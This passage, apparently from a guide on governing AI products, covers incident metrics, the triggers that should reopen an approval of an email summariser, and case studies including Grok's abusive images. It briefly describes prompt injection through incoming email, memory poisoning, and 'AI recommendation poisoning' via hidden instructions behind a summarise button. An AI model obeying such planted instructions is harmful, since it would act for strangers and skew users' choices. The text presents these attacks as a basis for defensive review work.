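A few other figures help show whether reports are rising because of more harm or better detection. If the company re-reviews the same number of random releases every year with the same methods, a rise in the error rate is hard to attribute to better detection. The time between launch and discovery should fall as monitoring improves. The company can also track the share of serious faults it found before outsiders did. If total reports double while outsiders' share falls from 80% to 40%, better detection is a likely explanation,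 but the company should worry if reports double and journalists find most of the faults.

If an executive promises to halve the number of incidents, the easiest way to keep that promise is to make incidents harder to report. Managers need to understand this before they see the incident counts.

### When an approved product needs another review

An approval applies only to the product, users and conditions that reviewers examined. The company has to decide in advance which changes end the approval, because a team that decides after making a change will usually conclude that it was too small to matter.

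| Trigger | Why the approval may no longer hold | What to test on the email summariser |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | Its behaviour may differ even if the feature looks the same | All the original tests |
| New tools | A bad sentence can become a bad action | Whether a stranger's email can make it send a reply |
| Memory | One bad input can affect answers for months | Whether an email can plant a false preference |
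| New users | Different people face different harms | Its answers to teenagers, or in a new language |
| An incident | Something that reviewers believed was wrong | The fault, its variations, and similar products |

Britain's Online Safety Act contains a general version of this rule, requiring online services to update their risk assessments before making significant changes. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X partly to determine whether the company had done this. People can disagree about which changes are "significant", so a company's own list should be more specific.

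Software can detect several of these triggers without relying on the product team. The release system can check whether the model's version number has changed or the product has requested permission to send mail, and block the update until someone reviews it. Some triggers don't need a full review. After a model change, the company could rerun the summariser's automatic tests and call in a reviewer only if the results got worse, so keeping 200 applications up to date on a shared model would take much less work. A person should always review a new tool, because the old tests can't cover something the product couldn't do before.

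New groups of users are harder to detect, since a product's audience can change without any decision by the company. A homework helper for adults at evening classes may become popular with 12-year-olds. Microsoft studied 37.5 million anonymised Copilot conversations to learn how people use the product, and a similar study could reveal uses that aren't on the review form. Finding children among the users is harder. Huamani and Schuettler note that many of the measures the New Mexico judge ordered depend on Meta knowing users' ages, and that it is unclear what proof of age the company could ask for.

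A newly discovered attack should also trigger a new review, even if the product hasn't changed. Microsoft's researchers have described "AI recommendation poisoning", in which a website hides instructions behind a "summarise with AI" button. One click can give an assistant a lasting instruction to favour a certain company's products. If a reviewer approved an assistant with memory before anyone knew of this attack, her approval doesn't cover it, though she did nothing wrong.

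After an incident, the company has to test the fix as well as the fault. AI Forensics found that about half of the pictures in its sample of Grok's output on X in the last week of 2025 showed people in minimal clothing. X then restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but did not remove the ability. By 13–14 January the share was below 10%, so some safeguards had evidently had an effect. A reviewer who looked only at this fall of at least four-fifths might have closed the case, but in June Pixel Envy wrote that Grok was still generating abusive pictures.
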